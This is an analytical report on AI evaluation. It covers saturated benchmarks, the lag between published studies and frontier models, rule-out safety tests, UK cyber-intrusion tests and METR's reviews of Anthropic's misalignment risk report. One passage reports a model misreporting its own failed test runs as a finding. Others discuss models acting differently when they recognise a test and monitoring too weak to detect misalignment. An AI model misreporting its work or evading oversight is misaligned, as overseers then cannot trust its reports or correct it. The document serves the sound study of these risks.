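A test launched when scores are very low lasts longer but gives less information at first. At a score of 10%, a test gives 36% of its maximum information, and at 0.1% it gives only 0.4%. A test on which every model scores zero can't rank them, and nobody knows whether it will become useful in six months or six years. Launching when scores are close to 10% seems better, ideally with some easier items to connect the new test to an old one.

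GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology, started slightly above that range. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that the best model scored 12% when the set was released in November. Their company, the research firm SemiAnalysis, made the tasks with 14 specialist data suppliers, which suggests how much work it now takes to write hard questions.

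Epoch AI argues in its newsletter that the old design for reasoning benchmarks is obsolete. Those benchmarks used text-only tasks that were easy to grade and that a human expert could do better than AI within a few hours. New benchmarks have to give up at least one of these features, and the text-only format is the easiest to give up. When Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of an IKEA kit and asked models which step of the manual first used each part, top models scored only around 40%.

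Benchmark makers who no longer require that humans outperform AI can set tasks that no person has managed. FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of unsolved mathematics problems whose solutions a computer can check. Optimisation tasks can extend the range of measurement further, because there is usually a better result to find. PostTrainBench, for example, measures how well an AI system can improve another model through further training. Its human baseline is only a reference point, so a system can exceed it without saturating the test.

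### Judging real work

Tests come closer to ordinary work when they don't have to be easy to grade, because ordinary work often has no answer key. CRUX, a research collaboration, runs such evaluations in real settings. Epoch AI's newsletter also recommends using the systems people already have for judging one another. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria they used for human contestants. The newsletter suggests that AI systems could also compete for prizes at research conferences or submit articles to law reviews.

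In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results against the requirements for human employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues still count that as failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised each piece of that work.

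An automatic grader could easily miss mistakes like these. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of its test runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

In November Epoch AI tested newer models on its own work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of its index, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that they scored 82% and 65% on this work. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. Models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

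GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as GPT-6 Astra in October, while Anthropic's Fable models gained 17 points between the two rounds. If the tasks and grading stayed the same, the Fable update helped a great deal with this work and the Astra update did not. But there are only 11 tasks, so nearly the whole gap could come from two on which one model did almost perfectly and the other failed completely.

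A test can expire even if its tasks come from real work. By October, Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. As with CritPt, removing easy tasks lowers the average score, which can hide progress.

### What a single scale hides

A linked scale assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't strictly true and examine where their predictions failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. These differences are weak evidence that the models' developers concentrated on different skills.

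These differences can reverse a ranking. For example, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's overall index but trailed it in software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall but describes it as bad at software engineering. Fable 5.2 was far ahead on Epoch AI's own work but did not lead GDPx.

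The choice of benchmarks also affects how fast AI seems to improve. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. Models are easier to train in these fields because computers can check the answers. Scores on a scale built largely from such benchmarks may rise faster than models' ability at work that is harder to check.

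Converting one scale into another adds further error. Ho and colleagues found that ability on their scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. By their formula, a gain of 0.55 units a year corresponds to the time horizon doubling about every four months. But that relationship comes from benchmark tasks, which can be quite different from real work.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from Epoch AI's index with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Naam is an investor and commentator, and the comparison mixes different kinds of task, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.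 Even so, a gap this large is a good reason not to read a time horizon as the length of job a company can hand to an AI system.

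## How long does a published result describe current AI?

A study of AI often appears after newer models have replaced the ones it tested. In early 2026, for example, researchers at Oxford University reported that people who asked AI for health advice often got wrong answers, mostly because of how they phrased their questions. According to Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*, the participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, but ChatGPT has since moved to GPT-5.2. The study is still good evidence about those three models. Whether it describes current AI depends on how much newer models differ from them and which part of the conclusion a reader wants to use.

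### How far studies lag behind the best models

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), the largest study of this delay, covers 18,574 papers that test language models in medicine, law, programming, education, science and other fields. Nearly all the papers date from January 2022 to April 2026. Gringras and Salahshoor used an AI model to find them and extract their details. They then compared each paper's strongest model with the best model publicly available at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale linking many benchmarks. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which they could calculate it.

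A gap of 10.45 points is large, equal to about ten months of progress at the best models' rate of about 12.5 points a year over the period. A new generation within one company's product line, such as Claude Opus 4.6 after Claude Opus 4, adds about 12 points on average.

The gap also grew by about four points a year, because the models in new papers improved only about two-thirds as fast as the best ones.

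Many papers make the problem worse by describing their results too broadly. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general instead of the models tested. For example, an abstract might conclude that language models fail at clinical diagnosis when the study tested only GPT-4o mini. The estimate is 50.2% using one human coder's labels as the standard and 58.6% using the other's. It also doesn't distinguish between papers that tested ten leading models and papers that tested a single cheap one, although a general claim is more reasonable in the first case.

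### The missing test dates

The median gap of 10.45 points depends heavily on a guess about when the tests took place. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse give a test date. For the rest, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. If it took place earlier, the best model at the time was weaker and the gap was smaller. Assuming a full year instead cuts the median gap to 3.83 points.

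Among the 746 papers that state a test date and use a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or three to four months of progress. Researchers who record the date may take more care to test recent models. Or the 180-day assumption may be too short, since the gap in the dated papers is close to the one-year result. If the assumption is too short, 10.45 points overstates how far behind researchers were when they ran their tests.

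Someone reading a new paper may care more about how far the tested model is behind the best one available on the day the paper appears, which can be measured without a test date. When Gringras and Salahshoor assumed no delay between testing and publication, they were in effect making this comparison for nearly every model. The median gap was then 14.84 points, or about 14 months of progress. Without test dates, it is hard to tell how much of that gap existed when the models were tested and how much built up afterwards.

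Vague model names are another source of error. In 995 of the papers from 2025 and 2026, the strongest model seems to be GPT-3.5 or older, but only 207 of them name GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Most of the others give only the name "ChatGPT". Gringras and Salahshoor treat this as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023, even though OpenAI has since changed the model behind that name. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead guessed the model from the paper's date, the median gap fell from 10.45 points to 9.01.

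### Measuring the delay in time

Two other studies measured the age of the tested models instead of their ability. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) searched 11,628 medical publications for model names. The median randomised trial tested a model released seven quarters earlier. For preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, the median was one quarter. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications from several fields, about three-quarters of them related to health. The newest model in each publication had a median age of 474 days.

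| Study | What it measures | Measured at | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gringras and Salahshoor | Index points between the strongest model tested and the best available | Test date, usually assumed | 10.45 points |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | Quarters since the latest release in the newest model family that the title or abstract names | Publication | 7 for randomised trials, 1 for preprints |
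| Gabashvili | Days since the release of the newest model tested | Publication | 474 days |

These measures can give very different results for the same paper. For example, a small model released last week may be much weaker than the best one available, while a year-old model may still be the best of its kind.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues' method tends to make models look newer than they are. If an abstract mentions only GPT-4, they assume the study used the latest version of GPT-4 available at publication, even if it actually used the original. Only 36% of the preprints named a model in the title or abstract, so the one-quarter figure may not be typical of preprints. Gabashvili, who tried to identify the specific model, found a median of 218 days for preprints, or more than two quarters.

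Despite these differences, the overall results are similar. Gabashvili's 474 days is about 15.6 months, and Gringras and Salahshoor's gap at publication is about 14 months of progress. Gabashvili also cites Kim and colleagues' study of 5,343 medical papers, which found a median model age of 14.2 months.

The median age rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, then fell slightly to 531 in 2026. But companies now release models so often that 97% of the 2026 publications appeared after a successor to the newest model they tested. That figure covers only the publications for which Gabashvili could identify a successor.

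### Why studies lag

Slow publication only partly explains why published results describe older models. Among 545 journal articles with usable submission dates, Gabashvili found that the median model was already 299 days old when the journal received the article. The journals then took a median of 137 days to publish the articles. Some of the 299 days may also be publication delay, because authors often submit an article to another journal after one rejects it.

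How well a published result describes current AI also depends on which model the researchers chose. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that 62% of randomised trials that named a model used a discontinued family, meaning one with no new release since the end of 2023, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials used models no older than those in other studies. They conclude that trials lag because of the models researchers choose, not because trials take a long time.

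That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Only 22 trials named a family still in development. The discontinued group also seems to include studies that identify their model only as "ChatGPT", although their participants may have used a newer model under that name. Half of the trials didn't specify a version, so many could be misclassified this way.

Researchers also often test a cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family is available. Gringras and Salahshoor found 4,014 papers that did this, with a median gap of 12.63 points between the two models. But that median depends on one release date. In nearly two-thirds of the papers, the two models are GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which count as a pair only because Gringras and Salahshoor use a release date for GPT-4 that is one day later than OpenAI's. With OpenAI's date, the median drops to 8.54 points.

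Nobody has measured how often cost was the reason. A cheaper model can also be the right one to test. A hospital that plans to use GPT-4o mini will find a trial of that model more useful than a trial of the most capable one, as long as the abstract doesn't generalise the result to all AI.

Regardless of a model's age, unreported test settings can make it look weaker than it is. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, which lets them work through a problem before answering, but only 21.2% of the full papers on such models state whether it was on. For models that can use tools, such as web search, 5.6% of the papers report whether the model had access to them. When a paper omits these settings, a reader can't tell whether a model scored low because it lacked the ability or because it was tested without reasoning or tools.

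Gringras and Salahshoor show how the effects of different settings could add up by tracing a score on SWE-bench Verified from 80.8% down to 9.9% through nine downgrades, such as removing tools. This is only an illustration, because six of the nine steps are estimates and the three measured ones also switch to an older model.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a checklist of 13 items that authors should report. It covers the exact model and how the authors accessed it, the test dates, the settings and tools, and whether the conclusion matches the evidence. They want journals to reject without review any paper that omits any of three core items: the exact model version, whether the paper's claim is about the best models or a particular tier, and whether reasoning was on. Reporting all three would take about two sentences.

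A separate version of the checklist makes the test date a condition for review, but the core items don't include it. They should, because missing dates are the main reason nobody knows whether the typical gap at the time of testing is closer to three points or ten.

### The age of a model and the age of a claim

A conclusion can still hold even when the model it was based on is old. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) separates a model's age from "claim currency", the extent to which a conclusion still holds after models and the systems around them have changed. The model's age is the same for every claim in a paper, but some claims may expire much sooner than others. Iacono divides claims into four types.

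| Type of claim | Examples | How fast it ages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current ability or ranking | Accuracy, leaderboard position, "AI cannot do this" | Fast; one major new model may be enough |
| Behaviour of a product in use | Refusals, speed, cost | Fast; any change to the product or its policies may matter |
| Error patterns and mechanisms | Types of mistake, effects of a prompting technique | Varies; a pattern may persist even if the score changes |
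| Effects on people and institutions | Trust, learning, workflow | Often slower, but still depends on the model |

Iacono's simplest remedy is dated wording, in which authors name the model, the test date and the settings and describe the result in the past tense. "AI often gives people wrong health advice" is a stale version of the Oxford finding. A dated version could read:

In one study, people who used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ for health advice often got wrong answers, mostly because of how they phrased their questions. ChatGPT has since moved to GPT-5.2, which the study did not test.

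The paper would also need to include the test dates and settings. The error rate it reports may change with the next model. Its finding about how people phrase questions may last longer, because a new model doesn't immediately change how people ask them. But that finding could also go out of date if newer models get better at asking for missing details.

Iacono also recommends that authors add a short note when a journal accepts their paper. The note would list relevant models released since the tests and explain which conclusions they might affect. Writing it takes very little work and doesn't require new experiments.

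For important claims that are likely to change, Iacono suggests that researchers rerun a small part of their study on a successor model. They would choose this subset in advance, concentrating on borderline cases, difficult items and serious failures. They would publish the outcome as a dated addition, whether or not it supports the original conclusion, and leave the original analysis unchanged. Such a subset can show whether a conclusion is in doubt, but it can't give a new overall score because its cases are not typical.

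The framework is sensible, but no one has validated it. Iacono based it on 40 hand-picked papers and reports, which he or she coded alone. Only three of the 40 clearly included a rerun of any test on a successor. Nobody has checked whether different reviewers would assign the same claim to the same type, or whether a small rerun predicts the result of a full one. The table's entries are therefore reasonable guesses, too uncertain to serve as a schedule for discarding evidence.

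Gringras and Salahshoor stress that a study's conclusion may still be right even if the models it tested lag behind the best ones. It would be a mistake to dismiss every study of a superseded model. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, told Axios that the only checks on AI development are inside the companies, which is why independent studies are needed. Readers who accepted only results for the latest models would often have to rely on the companies' own tests.

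### What happened when researchers reran old evaluations

To find out whether a conclusion still holds, researchers have to repeat the evaluation with newer models. They have done this in only a few areas, and they may choose cases where they expect a change. These reruns therefore can't show what share of all published results would still hold, but they show that some kinds of claim can go out of date within about a year.

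Claims that a special technique beats an ordinary prompt seem especially short-lived. *What Survives the Next Model?* (Mozumder, Dwyer and Elbaum, 2026) compared complex software-engineering tools with a newer model given a single, automatically written prompt. For between 37% and 63% of the papers, the newer model beat the tool proposed only a year earlier. The tools that survived gave the model additional insights, which a better model could use even more effectively.

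*How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) examined tools that use AI to write software tests, and its findings held across three models. With one of those models, DeepSeek V3, plain prompting did much better than the specialised tools. But the whole dataset may have been in that model's training data, which could explain part of the difference.

Advice about prompting can go out of date for the same reason. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) compared models from December 2023, August 2024 and June 2025. The 2023 models usually answered a logic question with just "True" or "False", and telling them to reason step by step made them more accurate. Developers later built this technique into their models, so newer models already reasoned at length and the instruction made much less difference.

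*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested successive models on judging whether a document is relevant to a search and found no consistent improvement from one version to the next. In one test, Gemini Flash matched the reference judgements 42.7% of the time in version 2.5 and 48.3% in version 3.6, but did worse in versions 3.7 and 3.8. An old result on this task may therefore be closer to current performance than the model's age suggests.

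Patterns of failure may also last longer than scores. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) looked at mistakes that users gave no sign of noticing. The researchers had four more recent models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, answer real requests from old conversations to see whether the patterns found there still applied. The mix of failures was similar across the four. This is only weak evidence that the patterns persist, because the models gave single replies and many of the failures develop over a longer conversation. One of the four models, Claude Opus 4.6, also classified the failures.

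The effects of AI on people can change faster than Iacono's table suggests. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less.

Neither of the new estimates is reliable. The confidence interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more for the original programmers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the recruits. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers also said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the experiment probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. The 2025 result should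 no longer be used to describe current tools, even though there is no good number to replace it.

If a rerun changes both the AI system and the grader, a lower score could reflect a stricter grader rather than a worse system. *CARE-MH* (2026) repeated evaluations of AI systems for mental health support, in which another AI model grades the answers. With the original grader and the same tested systems, the results were nearly identical to the published ones. Newer or substitute systems produced very different results on several measures. When newer models graded the old answers, they consistently gave lower scores than the original graders.

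Many older studies can't be rerun properly. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) found that only five of 69 studies using OpenAI's services were fit for reproduction. Missing model versions were one obstacle. Even a careful record may not help for long, because companies withdraw old models. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found that ten of the 15 models it named were no longer available in August 2026.

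The same researchers also found that only one of the seven claims and assumptions they audited in their study was still strongly supported. They found all the problems by reanalysing their existing data, without testing newer models. It is therefore worth checking that the original result was sound before paying for a rerun.

Researchers can make later reruns much easier by saving every answer from the original model, along with the prompts and settings. If that model becomes unavailable, they can still use a new grader to score its old answers alongside its successor's.

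## When can a safety test no longer show that a model lacks a dangerous ability?

Before releasing a model, a developer may have to argue that it can't do something dangerous, such as break into a company's network without human help. Testing the dangerous act itself is often illegal or too risky, so testers set an easier task that any model with the ability should manage. If the model fails, it probably lacks the dangerous ability. A safety test that uses failure as evidence in this way is a rule-out test.

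A test that is easier than a dangerous task can show that a model lacks the dangerous ability only if the model fails it. A model that passes may or may not be dangerous. Similarly, someone who can't swim one length of a pool can't swim the English Channel, but most people who can swim a length couldn't swim the Channel either.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that a model's failure at an easier task is convincing evidence that it can't do a dangerous one only if success at the easier task is necessary for success at the dangerous one. For example, a model that can't write code to break into a network might still get in by persuading an employee to hand over a password.

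### How a test loses its value as evidence

Suppose testers think a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before they test it. Dangerous models pass the test 95% of the time and harmless ones 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous, and 95 of those would pass. Of the 900 harmless models, 45 would pass. Since 95 of the 140 passing models would be dangerous, a pass raises the chance of danger from 10% to about 68%. A failure lowers it to 0.6%.

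In general, if p is the starting estimate, a the pass rate of dangerous models and b the pass rate of harmless ones, then:

P(dangerous | pass) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

As AI improves, a larger share of models without the dangerous ability pass the easier task too. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have the dangerous ability, and 95 of those pass. If 90% of the other 900 also pass, that adds 810 passes, so a pass raises the estimated chance that a model has the ability only from 10% to 10.5%.

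| Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a failure | Share of all models that fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 68% | 0.6% | 86% |
| 50% | 17% | 1.1% | 46% |
| 90% | 10.5% | 5.3% | 9.5% |

A failure also becomes weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability. In the last row, a failure only halves the estimate, and fewer than one model in ten fails, so the test rarely gives a reassuring result.

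The starting estimate should also rise as models improve. If testers start at 50%, a pass on the easy test raises their estimate only to 51%. The test gives the developer no evidence that its model is safe, though it doesn't show that the model is dangerous either.

### What developers use instead

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities. It also reports that the model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder test. The score on the rebuilt version may be lower because the recent vulnerabilities are harder, or because the model saw some of the older ones in training.

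The rebuilt test can rank models again because it leaves room for higher scores, but it can rule out a dangerous ability only if the model fails. If 39% is roughly the share of recent vulnerabilities that Astra can exploit, Astra clearly has the ability to some degree.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, shows the same problem. Astra averaged 100% on individual challenges in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 94% and 85% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On evading detection, the two models were almost equal at 52% and 51%. The remaining evidence of a limit was that Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened (thoroughly secured) target.

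OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety policy. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-secured critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-secured targets when given only a broad goal. It had placed GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". "Cannot rule out" is an honest way to report a test that the model has passed, because passing doesn't prove that the model has reached the threshold.

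Anthropic has had a similar problem with tests of whether AI could automate research and development. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of the same name, says that the company's best task-based tests have saturated. Anthropic kept its "low" rating for this risk, but with noticeably less confidence.

Outside testers had no better tests. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It said it would need more hard tasks to establish one by testing alone. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement on the trend across earlier models, some information from Anthropic, and weaknesses it had noticed, such as misreading subtle instructions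 and choosing poor measures of success.

Arguing from the trend is reasonable, but it provides a different kind of evidence from a failed test. When a model fails a test, outsiders can see what it couldn't do. The trend argument assumes that the next model won't far exceed the trend, which is part of what the test was supposed to check.

Another replacement is a human uplift study, in which researchers measure how much an AI system helps people with a harmful task, or with a safe substitute for it. This removes some of the guesswork about whether a model with a high quiz score would give practical help. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company has very strong biological safeguards because it had "seen concerning results in bio uplift trials". Such trials are slow, and the model may have a successor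 before the participants finish.

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, calls the wider problem the "evals gap". Convincing safety claims need more and better tests as models improve, and the supply of tests may not keep up.

### The UK's cyber tests, April to December 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. Within eight months, models went from almost never beating these tests to beating them in every completed run.

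The first network, The Last Ones, simulates a small company with weak defences. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was second. It succeeded in two of ten attempts according to gentic.news, but three of ten according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A newer version of Mythos Preview then did better on The Last Ones and completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before.

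AISI's hardest network so far, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security, and its designers didn't plant a way in.

| Reported | Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Later in 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 or 3 of 10 |
| Later in 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
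| Later in 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| 1 December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| 1 December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| 1 December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. It concludes that the result doesn't show that someone using the public version could break into a real company.

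AISI's Zero Energy test put models on an undefended network, with their safeguards off and a head start. These conditions suit a test meant to rule out a dangerous ability, because a model that fails under them is unlikely to get into a defended network with its safeguards on. But the two newest models passed, so the test can't rule out the ability in them. AISI says the result still supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both, because Zero Energy is much closer to the real danger than a set of short exercises. Fewer harmless models should be able to pass a test like that, so a pass is stronger evidence of danger.

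The results also qualify Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra couldn't beat fully hardened targets. Zero Energy was hardened too, and Astra got in every time it completed a run. The two evaluators may have meant different things by "hardened", and the setup error may have affected the results. Even so, Irregular's finding is no longer good evidence that Astra can't break into a well-secured network.

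Replacing a test that a model has beaten takes time. Experts spent five months building the cyber test Zero Energy (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*). AISI had expected it to last "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the test, and OpenAI released it only about two months before GPT-6 Astra.

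Rule-out tests are also commonly used to give early warning. Developers look for a precursor, an ability that should appear before the dangerous one, and plan to act when a model shows it. Barnett and Thiergart note that this works only if the gap between the two abilities is large enough, and testing frequent enough, for someone to notice in time. Sudden improvement makes that harder. On Zero Energy, results went from no successes to success in every completed run from one release to the next.

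Ten failed attempts are also weak evidence that an attacker who can make many more would fail. If a model has a 1 in 20 chance of success on each independent attempt, it would fail all ten about 60% of the time, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts. Those 100 attempts would cost about $17,000 at $168 each, the median cost AISI gives for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy.

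### How a failure expires without any change to the model

A model's failure on a safety test can also stop being good evidence because testers get better at using the same model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. On CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common kind of memory error in software. Project Naptime then tested the same model with a better harness, and the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

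Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can set a lower limit on a model's abilities but not an upper one, because nobody can be sure of having found the best way to use it.

In the earlier calculation, suppose weak elicitation from a poor harness makes dangerous models fail the test 30% of the time instead of 5%, while harmless models still fail 95% of the time. A failure then lowers a 10% estimate of the risk to 3.4%, not 0.6%. A developer who still assumed the 5% rate would underestimate the risk almost sixfold.

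AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how much the computing budget, one part of elicitation, can affect results. AISI ran models with a range of token limits. The models solved about 8% of its short cyber tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks needed up to 50 million. AISI had previously allowed 2.5 million per short task. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million.

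With a fixed token budget, a model runs out of tokens on the longest tasks first, so a test can miss its ability to complete them. Across AISI's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the number of tokens a model needs rises with the time a skilled person would take, raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A tight budget is most misleading about the abilities that matter most for safety, because serious attacks tend to be long. For example, AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours.

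The error also grows with newer models, which gain more from a large budget than older ones did. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, one recent model's time horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours. A tester who keeps the old budget for consistency will underestimate each new model by more than the last.

More computing doesn't help on every test. On HealthBench, a test of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. If the score was still rising when the budget ran out, a negative result gives only a lower limit on the model's ability. If the score had levelled off, the budget probably wasn't the reason for the failure, although a better harness might still change the result. AISI is trying to define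 "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether models have stopped reaching harder tasks as the budget grows.

Falling prices can also make a test result out of date. Resources that only a government can afford this year may be affordable for a criminal group next year. The model will then be more dangerous in practice, even if a test using those resources would give the same score.

How much elicitation is enough depends on the danger. Barnett and Thiergart say that for misuse by people, testers only have to be better than the attackers at getting results from the model. Testers can have advantages, such as access to a version without safety training or the chance to train the model further on the dangerous task. But those advantages disappear if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that define it) or the developer publishes them. Attackers can then keep improving their methods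 for as long as they like.

Testers can show that a model is unable to cause harm on its own only if they bring out close to its full ability, and nobody knows how to confirm that they have. Models that recognise a test may also behave differently in it than in use, which weakens any result about behaviour.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

When a developer's tests can't rule out a danger, outsiders have to judge the rest of its argument. Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low".

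Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds this estimate from eight claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without getting caught. Others concern how likely dangerous misalignment is and whether Anthropic's safeguards would catch it. The report lists several ways it could be wrong. For example, abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

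METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

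This kind of agreement can go out of date quickly. METR's conclusion rested mainly on the model's limited ability, so each improvement weakens it. If it had rested mainly on safeguards, it might have carried over to a somewhat more capable model. The evidence of limited ability was already thin, since METR hadn't found an upper limit for Mythos 5 with its own tasks in June. By October, Anthropic had also released Claude Opus 5, which came out after the report's July cut-off.

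METR describes its review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication or removed any part of it, but removed nothing. METR says it made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but didn't alter its conclusions. Anthropic doesn't seem to have replied publicly.

METR had more access when it reviewed another part of the same report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but said they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. In May, METR (2026) had found that the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion of "very low" risk. In both reviews, METR doubted that the evidence was good enough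 to exclude a higher risk.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, but outsiders who can't see the evidence behind them will have trouble telling when they no longer hold.

### Should tests come with expiry conditions?

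In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their safety tests and justify them to outside experts. If a developer can't do this for a high-risk system, the proposal would require development to stop. Tests would still be worth running for what they reveal, but the developer couldn't use them to argue that the system is safe.

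This rule is very demanding, because Barnett and Thiergart also say that many of the assumptions can't currently be justified. For example, nobody can show that warning signs will appear before a dangerous ability does. If regulators applied the rule strictly, it could amount to a ban on developing the most capable systems. People who would welcome such a ban should argue for it directly.

Expiry conditions would require a developer to say in advance what would show that an assumption is no longer true. This is often much easier than proving that the assumption is true. The conditions below are illustrative.

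| Assumption | Possible expiry condition |
| --- | --- |
| The easier task is necessary for the dangerous one | Someone demonstrates another route to the same harm |
| Harmless models usually fail | Half of the newest leading models pass |
| Testers brought out the model's full ability | A new harness or larger budget clearly raises the same model's score |
| Warning signs appear early enough | A new model passes the early-warning test and a much harder one at the same time |
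| Safeguards are working | Any group of users has access without them |

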